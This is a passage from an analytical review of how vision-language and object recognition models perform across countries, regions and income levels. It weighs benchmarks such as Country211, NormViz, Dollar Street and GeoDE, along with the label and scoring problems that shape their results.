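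ConfusedTourist also examines attention in Qwen3-VL-30B, meaning how strongly the model links each word of the prompt to each part of the picture. The heatmaps show much of the attention moving from the dish or garment to the flag. A few parts of the prompt drove this shift, including geographical words, fixed system markers and common function words. When the researchers removed the suspect words and told the model to judge by the object itself, attention often returned to the object and some answers improved. Others didn't, and one correct answer about a garment became wrong. The attention shift is therefore a plausible cause of the drop, but a handful of examples can't show how much of the drop it explains.

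In most photographs a flag is a good clue to the country, so following it isn't always a mistake in reasoning. A person unsure whether a blouse is Romanian or Ukrainian would probably use it too. Human scores on the altered pictures would show whether models rely on flags more than people do. The results still give a reason to distrust high scores on ordinary cultural photographs, where the surroundings usually agree with the answer and a model may be recognising the setting, as with the chessboard in Greece.

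### Rare knowledge, and rare for whom

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they reveal a cultural bias, on the grounds that tests such as GIMMICK ask about obscure things and models are bad at obscure things from anywhere. GIMMICK's results for Western questions support this view. GPT-4o got only 31.6% of them right, and the Western traditions include the irrigators' tribunals of Murcia and Valencia, which few Americans could identify. If models fail on two-thirds of the Western heritage questions, obscurity may also explain most of their failures on the African ones.

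Rarity depends on where one counts. A snack that millions of children in Assam eat every week is common there, but may hardly appear in the web pages and captions that models are trained on. BLEnD-Vis tests facts about ordinary life, and models still did much worse on Ethiopia than on the United Kingdom in the original text form. The sceptic's explanation may be correct, but it describes how the bias arises and does not show that there is none.

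Two studies relate models' output to counts from training data, though neither tests visual question answering. *CuRe* (2025) searched the captions used to train an image generator for the names of cultural artifacts and found that a few names were common and most were rare, particularly in art and architecture. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) studied what a language model writes about food and clothing in different cultures. The more training documents a culture had on the topic, the more often its dishes and garments appeared in generated text about other cultures, with rank correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing. Generated text about cultures with fewer documents on food also tended to mention more dishes from other cultures. These correlations are consistent with frequency causing the errors, but well-documented cultures may differ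 in other ways, such as having dishes that have spread abroad.

No published visual question answering study appears to control for how often a concept occurs online. Such a study could pair a Ghanaian dish with a Scottish dish that appears equally often in training captions, and ask the same kind of question about both. If models did equally well on the two, frequency would explain the gap, leaving only the question of whether developers should correct for it. If models still did worse on the Ghanaian dish, the cause would be something else, such as poorer photographs or captions that leave out the dish's name.

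The closest thing to a check is a comparison within the Philippines. Mindanao's heritage sites are less documented online than those elsewhere in the country, yet *Tanawpamana* reports the same average on the hard recognition questions, 69.1%, for Mindanao as for the other areas combined. But the test includes only 52 sites from Mindanao, so it could have missed a real difference of up to about 8 points. It also excludes the least documented sites, because each site needed a usable photograph online.

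CulturalVQA's human scores help show which knowledge is obscure. Iranian participants did far better than GPT-4o on the questions about Iran, so those questions were not obscure to them. In *Tanawpamana*'s hardest task, models identify which site holds a particular heritage designation, and the seven models scored between 34% and 59%. Many Filipinos might do no better, but the test has no human scores to check this against.

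## Which countries and regions recent models handle worst

If models fail mainly on things that are rare in their training data, they should do worst on the least documented countries, Western or not. Studies from 2025 and 2026 allow a better check of this than earlier tests, because one covers nearly every country and others examine differences within a single country.

### Naming the country in a photograph

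Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*. They used Country211, a collection of Flickr photographs sorted by GPS coordinates, with 100 pictures from each of 211 countries and territories. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, had to name the country where each picture was taken. The models answered freely in one version of the test and chose from a list in the other two. The wrong options were random countries in one list version and similar countries, mostly neighbours, in the other. The table shows average scores for ten of the sixteen regions.

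| Region | Free answer | Random options | Similar options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1% | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| East Asia | 43.6% | 83.8% | 71.6% |
| North America | 41.9% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| South-East Asia | 41.7% | 81.7% | 67.5% |
| North Africa | 31.9% | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 77.5% | 57.9% |
| Eastern Europe | 26.6% | 75.9% | 53.4% |
| South America | 20.4% | 68.7% | 70.9% |
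| Central Africa | 11.8% | 68.2% | 57.0% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 68.0% | 69.7% |

On open-ended questions, the models score much lower for Western Europe than for three Asian regions, and about the same as for North Africa. Kadiyala and colleagues conclude that the models favour a few countries that are probably heavily represented in their training data, such as India and the United States, rather than the West as a whole.

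The regional averages overstate Asia's lead over Western Europe, though. The South Asian figure is the unweighted average of eight countries, so the European one presumably gives Liechtenstein (6.2%) as much weight as Germany (54.8%). The five most populous countries in each region average 51.4% in Western Europe and 51.5% in South Asia.

The differences between individual countries are much larger. The five highest scores went to Japan (81.2%), India (78.3%), Iceland (69.0%), Morocco (67.8%) and the United States (67.2%), while Belgium got 21.0% and Austria 18.8%. In 57 of the 211 places, including Togo, Honduras and Moldova, the models were right less than 10% of the time. Namibia's score of zero is probably a labelling error, because common data software reads its country code, NA, as "not available". With similar options, Namibia got 83.4%.

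As on BLEnD-Vis, some countries score higher because the models guess them so often. All the models named the United States, India and Brazil too often, and they placed many photographs from Africa and rural South America in India. When the options are random, India is seldom on the list for a Central African photograph, and the gap between South Asia and Central Africa shrinks from 37 points to 17. Panama's score rose from 4.3% with free answers to 80.2% with similar options. The models can apparently tell Panama from its neighbours, but they rarely name it when it isn't offered as an option.

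Kadiyala and colleagues tried prompts in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, and found that the language changed average accuracy by less than 2%. Spanish prompts improved accuracy on photographs from Spain but made almost no difference on those from Latin America. Portuguese prompts improved accuracy on photographs from Brazil but lowered it on those from Portugal.

Naming a country is also a different skill from answering questions about it. A street in Vienna can look much like one in Munich, and a model could describe both correctly without knowing which is which. Austria's low score is therefore weak evidence of how well models understand Austrian life. A high score can be just as misleading. Kadiyala and colleagues found that writing in the background was especially helpful. Signs in Khmer strongly suggest Cambodia, while signs in Spanish could be from any of about twenty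 countries, but a model that recognises Khmer script may still not know what a Cambodian ceremony means. In GIMMICK, too, large models could usually pick a tradition's country, but GPT-4o failed most of the questions about the traditions themselves.

### Judging customs when the country is known

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of customs more directly, with 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. In one Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi in one picture and three in the other. Four is unlucky in Japan because the word for it sounds like the word for death. The model is told the country and has to classify each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly, which random guessing would do 11% of the time.

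The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of the pairs right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got 23.0%, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions doubled GPT-5.2's score to 45.3%, so misreading the pictures explains a good part of its failures.

For each country, Yerukola and colleagues counted how many models scored below their own overall average. The table shows these counts beside the free-answer scores from Country211.

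| Country | Models below their own average on NormViz | Country named correctly on Country211 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 17 of 21 | 56.0% |
| India | 17 of 21 | 78.3% |
| Indonesia | 16 of 21 | 48.8% |
| China | 15 of 21 | 58.8% |
| Peru | 15 of 21 | 54.8% |
| United States | 15 of 21 | 67.2% |
| Vietnam | 15 of 21 | 55.5% |
| Egypt | 3 to 6 of 21 | 60.5% |
| Brazil | 3 to 6 of 21 | 47.7% |
| France | 3 to 6 of 21 | 40.8% |
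| Argentina | 3 to 6 of 21 | 30.7% |

The results only partly support Yerukola and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle most with the Global South, meaning the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Kenya, India and Indonesia are hard, but Egypt, Brazil and Argentina are among the easiest countries, and the United States is as hard as China, Peru and Vietnam. Models don't do better on more recognisable countries either. The seven hard countries in the table average 60% on Country211, and the four easy ones average 45%.

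I wouldn't read much into the exact order, for several reasons.

The counts show how many models did worse than usual, but not by how much. All 21 models saw the same pairs, so a few badly chosen pairs would affect most of them at once. The United States has only 92 pairs, so a single model's score there has a margin of error of about 8 points. About 93% of all pairs rely on generated or edited pictures. Most models also recognise accepted customs far better than offences, so a country with more offences among its pairs would look harder even if models knew it just as well. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 58.8 out of 100 for accepted customs and 17.9 for offences.

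Training also changed how the countries ranked. Yerukola and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 64,000 generated pictures with explanations, and its score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%. Scores rose by 15 to 25 points in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and by 8 to 11 points in Europe, while the score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. In a smaller experiment, training on the customs that appear in the test worked hardly better than training on other customs (23.9% against 23.2%). The model therefore seems to have learned mainly how to do the task, and some of the original differences between countries may have come from its answering habits.

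### The Western comparison for Indian objects

*On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) includes a small pilot that provides direct evidence of a Western advantage. The paper's main test has 600 questions about the age, materials and manufacture of Indian museum objects, and GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 58.7%. For the pilot, the researchers asked GPT-4o two of the main test's six kinds of question about 84 Western objects from the Cleveland Museum of Art.

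| Question | Indian objects | Western objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which period is the object from? | 60.3% | 67.9% | 7.6 points |
| Which materials did not exist yet? | 85.3% | 97.6% | 12.3 points |

With 84 Western objects and 100 Indian questions of each kind, the margin of error is about 14 points for the first difference and 8 for the second. Only the difference on materials is too large to be explained by chance.

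The two sets differ in period as well as culture. The Indian objects range from prehistory to the present, while the Western ones are Greek and Roman, medieval, Renaissance or modern. GPT-4o correctly dated 77% of the Indian objects from the classical period but none of the nine from the Iron Age, so a different mix of periods could easily change the average by several points. The Cleveland museum also publishes its pictures freely online, and GPT-4o may have trained on them. Ranjan and colleagues call the result preliminary. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% and 92.1% on the same two kinds of question about Indian objects, but there are no Western scores to compare these with.

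### Poland, a European country that models often miss

Poland is a fairly rich member of the European Union, but models named it correctly for only 28.8% of its photographs on Country211, about half the rate for Kenya. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about Poland using PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 human-written questions about 1,117 pictures. The questions cover the country's art, history, geography, traditions and language.

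Qwen3.5-397B in reasoning mode scored highest of the 16 models, at 71.5%. Gemma 4 31B, also in reasoning mode, scored 66.8%, GPT-5.4 65.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 65.6%. Random guessing would score 16.8%. Under the strict scoring, a multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks it again each time the options rotate, and one wrong capital letter can make a written answer fail.

A small group of the questions tests general image understanding and needs little knowledge of Poland. The four best models scored 79% to 87% on these, 71% to 75% on culture and tradition (such as food and religion), and only 51% to 60% on art and entertainment (such as books and films). The general questions may be easier, and without a matching French or Kenyan test, we can't tell whether questions about Poland are harder for these models than questions about other countries.

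The effect of language depended on the model. Translating a sample of the questions into English or German lowered the leading Qwen model's score by about 7 points, but English raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 8 points. GPT-5.4 also did better in English. An English-only test could therefore underestimate one model's knowledge of Poland and overestimate how useful another would be to someone writing in Polish.

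### Differences within India and Bangladesh

A single score for India can hide a model's weakness on particular states. For *IndicVisionBench*, Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025) collected about 4,000 pictures from across India's states and territories and tested eight models in English and ten Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them, did well on most of the country but was consistently weak on the culture of the eastern state of Odisha, whatever the language of the question. The other models also had trouble with it.

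Elsewhere in India, weaknesses varied by model. Gemma 3 did relatively well on Punjabi, Marathi and Bengali material, while Chitrarth-1, an Indian model that supports all ten languages, did worst on Odia and Punjabi material. Asking in the local language didn't reliably help. The models generally answered best in English, followed by Hindi and Bengali.

Some of the questions contain a false premise. Such a question might ask about the wrong festival, for example, and the model has to point out the mistake. These are the average scores out of 10 for questions in English:

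| Model | Ordinary short questions | Questions with a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Chitrarth-1 | 6.3 | 0.03 |

Chitrarth-1 almost never objected to false assumptions in the questions, despite its training in Indian languages. A model like this can score well on ordinary questions, whose assumptions are true, and still mislead a user who is mistaken about a picture. Faraz and colleagues did not ask the same kind of question about Western pictures, so the weakness may have little to do with India. Gemini's lead also needs some caution, because Gemini models drafted the questions, which people then corrected, and GPT-4o graded the written answers.

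Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*, compared how models handle different dialects in Bangladesh. They used 1,152 pictures of Bengali life and asked the same questions in standard Bangla and five regional dialects. Models did worse with the dialects, especially when writing captions, so a test in standard Bangla overestimates how well they would serve someone from Sylhet or Chittagong. A language model produced the dialect versions and native speakers checked only a sample, so unnatural wording may account for some of the drop. In PoVisLE, models also did worst on questions about Polish dialects and regional words.

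### What best explains the pattern

National wealth explains little of the difference in accuracy between countries. On Country211, models recognised Kuwait 12.8% of the time, Luxembourg 13.3% and Qatar 19.5%, far less often than Nepal, Cambodia or Kenya. Household income may still matter within a country, but national scores don't measure that.

Region and language are also poor predictors of a country's score. In South America, Peru scored 54.8% and Paraguay 6.2%, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst regions. Mexico and Honduras share a language and are close together, but scored 53.2% and 4.7%. Population doesn't explain the scores either, since the Democratic Republic of Congo, with over 100 million people, scored 6.8% and Iceland, with about 400,000, scored 69.0%.

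Of the possible explanations, a country's presence on the web best fits how well models name it. Iceland, Morocco, Greece and Cambodia attract many tourists, who take and share photographs, and the countries that models name too often are large and heavily documented. But Kadiyala and colleagues inferred this from the models' answers and didn't count training pictures. Iceland's landscape and Cambodia's script are also distinctive, which would make those countries easier to recognise even if pictures of them were no more common. Counting the captions that mention each country in an open training collection would help separate the two explanations.

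A country's web presence explains much less about how well models answer questions about customs. India is one of the easiest countries for models to name but one of the hardest on NormViz. On CulturalVQA, GPT-4o scored higher on Brazil and India than on Germany. Whether a country is Western is therefore a poor predictor of how well the stronger models handle it, although it was a fairly good predictor for some open models of 2024, such as InternVL.

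Sub-Saharan Africa is the region that models most consistently handle poorly. It had the lowest scores in GIMMICK, GPT-4o scored lowest on Nigeria in CulturalVQA, and Kenya tied with India as the hardest country on NormViz. Results also vary widely within the region. On Country211, models recognised Nigeria 47.3% of the time, nearly as often as the United Kingdom, but Togo only 2.3%.

An average over countries also depends on how much weight each country gets. If a model's accuracy on India rose by 10 points, its average over the 211 places in Country211 would rise by only about 0.05 points, the same as for a 10-point rise on Liechtenstein, although India has more than a sixth of the world's people. A model's score for India could also rise without any improvement on images from Odisha, a state of more than 40 million people.

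## Object recognition: do gains on standard tests carry over to homes around the world?

Object recognition, in which a model names the main object in a photograph, is a simpler task than VQA, and researchers have measured rates of progress on it across many models. In the largest study, gains on ImageNet, the standard test, came with much smaller gains on photographs of homes around the world. Part of that difference comes from how the tests label and score the pictures.

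### Six systems on photographs from 264 homes

DeVries and colleagues tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things, such as soap, beds and stoves, from 264 homes in 54 countries. The collection also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The researchers dropped vague labels such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 pictures of 117 kinds of object.

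Five of the systems were the February 2019 versions of commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM. The sixth, a model trained on public data, scored 78.8% on ImageNet. Each system made five predictions per picture, and people judged whether any prediction matched the label.

On average, the six systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on pictures from households with incomes below $50 a month than on pictures from those with incomes above $3,500. All six were less accurate for poorer households. Accuracy was also 15 to 20 points lower on pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on those from the United States. For a picture of soap in a Nepali home, every system's predictions included "food".

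These are differences in level, not in rate.

### The slopes of 98 models

Richards and colleagues tested 98 models, from small networks trained only on ImageNet to versions of CLIP, which were trained to match pictures with text using up to 2 billion captioned pictures from the web. The researchers measured the rate of progress on a test as the number of points gained on it for each point gained on ImageNet.

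| Test | How its pictures differ from ImageNet's | Slope | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | household objects from around the world | 0.53 | 18.9 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs of the same kind | 1.18 | 37.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | drawings | 1.37 | 63.0 points |
| ObjectNet | odd angles and backgrounds | 1.46 | 51.8 points |
| ImageNet-Rendition | art and other renderings | 1.50 | 73.4 points |

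The last three are standard tests of robustness, meaning how well a model performs on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Their slopes average 1.44, compared with 0.53 for Dollar Street, so a model 10 points better on ImageNet was typically 14.4 points better on these tests but only 5.3 points better on Dollar Street. The ratio of the two slopes is 2.7, though the paper's summary gives it as 2.5. The total gains differ even more, at an average of 62.8 points on the robustness tests and 18.9 on Dollar Street.

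The revised version, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, ICLR 2024), keeps these slopes and gains but describes them less accurately. According to its abstract, accuracy on ImageNet has improved 2.5 times as fast as accuracy on the global data. But ImageNet's slope against itself is 1 by definition and the global data's is 0.53, so the ratio is 1 / 0.53, or about 1.9. This means that about half of an ImageNet gain carries over to homes around the world.

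The slope compares better models with worse ones, and the better models are not necessarily newer. Many of the weaker models are small networks designed to use little compute. Replacing one with a large network from the same year would move results along the line, just as a decade of research would.

### Why the robustness tests rose so fast

The 2.7 figure depends as much on the tests where scores rose quickly as on the one where they rose slowly. ResNet-50, a common older model, scores 76.3% on ImageNet and averages 30.3% on the robustness tests. A large CLIP model scores almost the same on ImageNet, 76.2%, but averages 73.8% on the three tests in the table. Its average robustness score is more than 40 points higher than ResNet-50's, with no gain on ImageNet.

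This is probably because CLIP trained on pictures from across the web, including many drawings and artworks, while ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's photographs. The steep slopes are partly due to this change in training data, on tests where older models had done very badly and had more room to improve. ImageNet-V2 is a fairer comparison because its pictures are ordinary photographs, and its slope is 2.2 times that of Dollar Street.

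The same numbers partly support the critics. Training on billions of web pictures greatly reduced the models' weakness on sketches, but it helped much less with photographs of kitchens in Burkina Faso. If the web covered those kitchens as well as it covers drawings, Dollar Street scores would probably have jumped too.

### Labels that limit the score

A flat slope can also mean that a test stops good models from showing what they recognise. Models trained on ImageNet can give only its 1,000 names, so Richards and colleagues used an existing list that matches each Dollar Street label to one of them. Many of the matches are poor:

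| Dollar Street label | The only answer that counts |
|---|---|
| washing clothes/cleaning | washing machine |
| doing dishes | dishwasher |
| soap for hands and body | soap dispenser |
| medication | medicine cabinet |
| roof | tile roof |
| ceiling | tile roof |

If a picture shows someone washing clothes in a bucket, a model that answers "bucket" gets no credit.

The CLIP models and one similar model had a different problem, because they chose among the original Dollar Street labels, some of which overlap. The list has both "sofa" and "couch", and it has "get water", "pouring water" and "pouring drinking water". A model could identify the object and still be marked wrong for choosing a near-synonym of the correct label. These models include some of the strongest in the study, so the overlap probably flattened the line.

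Some labels are doubtful. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), annotators disputed the labels of 18.1% of the pictures they examined. A second group, from several continents, rejected the disputed labels in just under half of their judgements, which suggests that around 9% of the pictures have labels most people wouldn't use. Annotators from the region where a picture was taken rejected the labels about as often as outsiders did, so local meanings of words don't explain the disputes.

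The disputes centered on toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes. DeVries and colleagues explain that Dollar Street sometimes labels objects by how a family uses them, so a pot that keeps food cool in a poor home is labeled a refrigerator.

Suppose bad labels make 40% of the pictures impossible to get right. A model that recognises half of the objects would score 30%, and one that recognises 80% would score 48%. The 30-point difference in ability would shrink to 18 points in the scores, turning a true slope of 1 into 0.6. The disputed labels alone are too few to do this. Adding the poor matches to ImageNet's names might be enough, but nobody has counted how many pictures those affect.

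### The gap between Europe and Africa

Comparing regions within Dollar Street removes some of these problems, because all regions share the same label list. Richards and colleagues found that accuracy rose almost twice as fast on the European pictures as on the African ones. The accuracy gap between the two regions grew from 5.4 points among the weakest models to 19.1 among the strongest.

The low starting figure may be misleading, because a model that recognises little anywhere can't have a large gap in percentage points. A model that was right 10% of the time in Africa and 15% in Europe would have a gap of 5 points, even though it was 50% more accurate in Europe. Among more capable models the gap grew much less, from an average of 14.5 points for the ResNet family to 17.0 for the best CLIP model.

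The label list may also fit some regions worse than others. The label "washing machine" probably matches how people do laundry in Sweden better than in Burundi. A stronger model's measured accuracy would then rise more in Europe even if its ability to recognise objects had improved equally across regions.

### No widening on GeoDE

Results differ on GeoDE, a second global collection. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object for *GeoDE*, which has 61,940 pictures spread about evenly over six regions. Richards and colleagues found that better ImageNet scores did not predict a larger or smaller gap on this collection, and accuracy rose at similar rates across its regions.

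Ramaswamy and colleagues illustrate this with their own results for two models, a small version of CLIP and a model whose final training used ImageNet pictures.

| Region | ImageNet model | CLIP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 85.8% | 15.9 points |
| Latin America | 68.6% | 84.4% | 15.8 points |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 84.0% | 14.6 points |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 81.9% | 14.6 points |
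| East Asia | 63.3% | 79.9% | 16.6 points |
| Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% | 16.0 points |

Africa trails Europe by about 7 points in both columns, so the two regions gained about the same number of points. Measured by the share of errors removed, however, Europe gained more, because CLIP removed 53% of the errors on European pictures and 43% of those on African ones.

GeoDE is an easier test than Dollar Street by design. Contributors had to photograph a single object in good light, with nothing in front of it, filling at least a quarter of the picture. These rules remove much of what makes Dollar Street hard, including dark rooms and cluttered shelves. Label matching is also more lenient, with any of about 25 breeds counting as "dog".

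GeoDE's collection requirements may also remove part of the real problem. People who sign up for paid online work and own a phone with a good camera are unlikely to live on less than $50 a month. If poor homes are darker and more crowded, a test that requires well-lit photos will leave out a difficulty that people in those homes would have with a recognition app. GeoDE is therefore good evidence that location alone need not slow progress, but weak evidence about the poorest households.

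Even so, GeoDE's total gain across the 98 models was 33.5 points, close to the 37.7 for ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs of the same kind as ImageNet's. Richards and colleagues say that both global collections show the same lag. That is true when they are compared with the robustness tests, but GeoDE hardly lags behind ImageNet-V2.

### Poverty or place

The Europe–Africa comparison on Dollar Street is largely a comparison between rich and poor homes. Gustafson and colleagues counted 55% of the African pictures as coming from low-income households, and none of the European ones.

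Two checks suggest that income and location both matter. DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2,221 pictures from India and still found higher accuracy for richer homes, which location can't explain. In the revised version of their paper, Richards and colleagues compared Europe with Africa within the same income quarter, using a small CLIP model, and found a gap of 6.6 points in one quarter and 8.7 in another. Most models in the study had overall gaps of around 15 points, so income may account for roughly half of the difference, although the paper doesn't give this model's overall gap.

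The measured effect of income depends on how answers are scored. Gustafson and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy, again with five guesses allowed, was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. DeVries and colleagues had found a gap of only 10 points between their lowest and highest income groups. The two studies tested different systems and used different income bands, but DeVries and colleagues also had people judge whether a guess fitted the picture, while Gustafson and colleagues relied on fixed labels. People can accept reasonable answers that don't match a fixed label, and such answers may be more common for poor homes.

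### Texture, dark rooms and toothbrushes on walls

To find out which visual features are associated with the errors, Gustafson and colleagues had annotators compare each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same object, which were the ones a standard model recognised most confidently. The annotators marked which of 16 features, such as colour, pose, background or texture, made each Dollar Street picture different.

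Annotators marked texture for 10.2% of the pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more common it was among a model's errors than among all pictures. For CLIP on pictures from low-income homes, texture had the highest value, at 1.7, followed by partly hidden objects and dark lighting. For sofas in Africa, texture's value was 7.2. Models with very different designs and training methods shared these weaknesses.

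The ranking shows which pictures are more likely to lead to errors, but it doesn't show what causes most of the errors. By the researchers' formula, a value of 1.7 means the feature is 2.7 times as common among errors as among all pictures. If 10.2% of low-income pictures have an unusual texture, then about 28% of the errors do, and the other 72% must have some other explanation.

Training a ResNet-50 to rely less on texture had a similarly limited effect. The model gained 4.1 points on the low-income pictures marked for texture, but only 0.8 points on Dollar Street as a whole. When Richards and colleagues tested the same kind of training, the gap between regions on Dollar Street rose from 15.2 to 16.2 points.

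Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy, so poor cameras don't explain the errors. The number of training pictures per object also explained little. But that number doesn't distinguish pictures of stoves in Africa from pictures of stoves elsewhere, so the geography of the training data could still be to blame.

The setting and the type of object also vary by region. In *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022) found that most toothbrushes in North American and European pictures were in bathrooms, while those elsewhere appeared against walls, on roofs and in other places. Brooms made up a larger share of "cleaning equipment" outside those two regions. Models did somewhat worse on objects whose mix of types differed more between regions, with a correlation of 0.44 across 40 kinds of object. When they examined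 individual errors, they found that the model often attended to the background instead of the object, much as later models did with flags in ConfusedTourist.

### Retraining only the last layer

Richards and colleagues then tried a remedy that takes little computation. They took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns the features from earlier layers into object names. They used some Dollar Street pictures for the retraining and others for the test.

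| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Dollar Street, gap between regions | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE, accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GeoDE, gap between regions | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The gap fell by 68% on Dollar Street and 66% on GeoDE. The abstract of the paper's first version described the drop as "over two-thirds", but the revised abstract omits that claim.

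The Dollar Street result comes from in-domain training, which also raises VQAv2 scores, so a large gain was to be expected. Training a new last layer doesn't change the features that the earlier layers extract, so those layers must already have carried most of the information needed to tell these objects apart. Even 5% of the training pictures raised accuracy from 23.5% to 52.8%. Many of the original errors were therefore probably failures to match those features to Dollar Street's names, which again points to the labels.

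GeoDE is the better test of whether the remedy carries over, because the model had not trained on its pictures, but the GeoDE results conflict. In an experiment added to the revised paper, retraining on all of the Dollar Street training data left a GeoDE gap of 4.3 points, barely less than the original 4.9, while retraining on half of it left a gap of 2.6. The paper doesn't explain why these results differ from the 1.6-point gap in its main table. Average accuracy on GeoDE rose by about 11 points in both experiments, so that gain looks reliable, but the reduction in the gap may not be.

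### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the full analysis with recent models. The nearest results cover parts of it.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of Google DeepMind models that match pictures with text, as CLIP does. The largest scores 85.0% on ImageNet without training on its examples. Models in the comparison score about 50% to 55% on Dollar Street and 91% to 95% on GeoDE, and the new family reduced the difference between income groups only slightly. Both datasets are global collections of mostly household objects, so geography alone can't explain a gap of about 40 points. The gap fits the view that Dollar Street's labels and difficult photographs lower its scores, while GeoDE is approaching its ceiling and will soon be of little use for measuring rates of progress.

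In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) tested 27 ImageNet-trained models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. They wanted to predict how models would rank on unfamiliar pictures using only the models' answers to ImageNet pictures. They gave each model a score, which is high when the model gives similar answers to two pictures of the same kind of object and different answers to pictures of different kinds. Ranking the models by this score closely matched their ranking on Dollar Street (rank correlation of at least 0.905). The correlation was still 0.80 after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy, so the score can help predict how models with equal ImageNet accuracy will differ on Dollar Street. But a rank correlation doesn't show how much Dollar Street accuracy rises with ImageNet accuracy. Every model could keep its rank while gaining half a point on Dollar Street for each point on ImageNet. Most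 of the models are also familiar designs from earlier years.

### What carries over to visual question answering

Answering most questions about a picture requires recognizing what is in it. A model that mistakes soap for cheese will also get the soap's use wrong. Many vision-language models use CLIP, SigLIP or a similar network to process the picture before a language model writes the answer, so they may have the same trouble as that network with dark rooms and unfamiliar stoves.

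Other parts of the result may not carry over to visual question answering. A model that writes its own answer doesn't have to call a cooling pot a refrigerator. If the question names the pot, the model doesn't need to recognise it. Language models also supply knowledge about customs that a recognition network lacks. Progress on questions about a festival could therefore be faster or slower than progress on naming the objects in the photograph.

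No published study appears to have computed these slopes for VQA. The closest is a chart by Nayak and colleagues, which plots CulturalVQA accuracy against release date instead of scores on a general test. The averages behind the chart allow a rough calculation, using the three Western countries in place of the general test. Scores for the other eight countries rose by about 1.8 points for each point gained on the Western ones across all five models, and by about 1 point across the three open models alone. On Dollar Street, scores for Africa rose by a little over 0.5 points for each point gained on Europe.

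The 1.8 figure is based on only five models, far too few to trust, and comes mostly from the gap between open and closed models. Still, neither figure shows the slower progress outside the West that appears in Dollar Street.

A proper study would need several dozen models, from weak to strong, and a general test that none of them had trained on. Scores on both tests would need room to rise, which rules out VQAv2 for the best fine-tuned models. Both tests should use the same question format, scoring method and instructions to question writers, so that a bad label list or a strict answer key could not cause a flat slope. Researchers would also need scores from local people on the same questions. If Rwandans agree with one another on only 56% of answers, a model's slope for Rwanda will flatten as it approaches that figure, even if the model is still learning about the country.

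## How standard tests influence the choice of training data

The critics also claim that developers who rely on narrow tests build narrower models. Two studies from Google DeepMind provide the best evidence on this. In each, researchers trained models with the same design and amount of computing on different collections of web pictures, then compared them on standard and geographically diverse tests. The scores show which collection a developer would choose by looking only at ImageNet and COCO. But these models match pictures with captions rather than answer questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about VQA.

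### Learning from captions

SigLIP, the type of model used in both studies, has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. In training, the model receives thousands of web pictures with their captions at a time and estimates, for every combination of picture and caption, the probability that the two belong together. It first multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives a similarity s between −1 and 1. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−(ts − b))), where t and b are numbers learned in training. If t is 10 and b is 5, a similarity of 0.8 gives a probability of 95%, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 5%. Training raises the estimates for real pairs and lowers them for all the others.

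The trained model can then name objects by choosing the name on a list that is most similar to the picture. In COCO retrieval, it has to find a picture's caption among those of many other pictures, or find the picture that fits a caption.

Many VQA models use such a picture network. When Tschannen and colleagues attached theirs to a language model, they left it unchanged during the first stage of training, because earlier work had found that this makes almost no difference to quality. If a network never learned from its web captions to tell an Ethiopian coffee pot from a teapot, the language model may get too little information to answer a question about the pot.

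### English captions or worldwide captions

Web captions come in many languages, but the developers of CLIP, SigLIP and several similar models kept only the English ones, which removes most of the data. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024) used about 3.4 billion English image-text pairs from WebLI, which contains more than 10 billion pairs in all languages.

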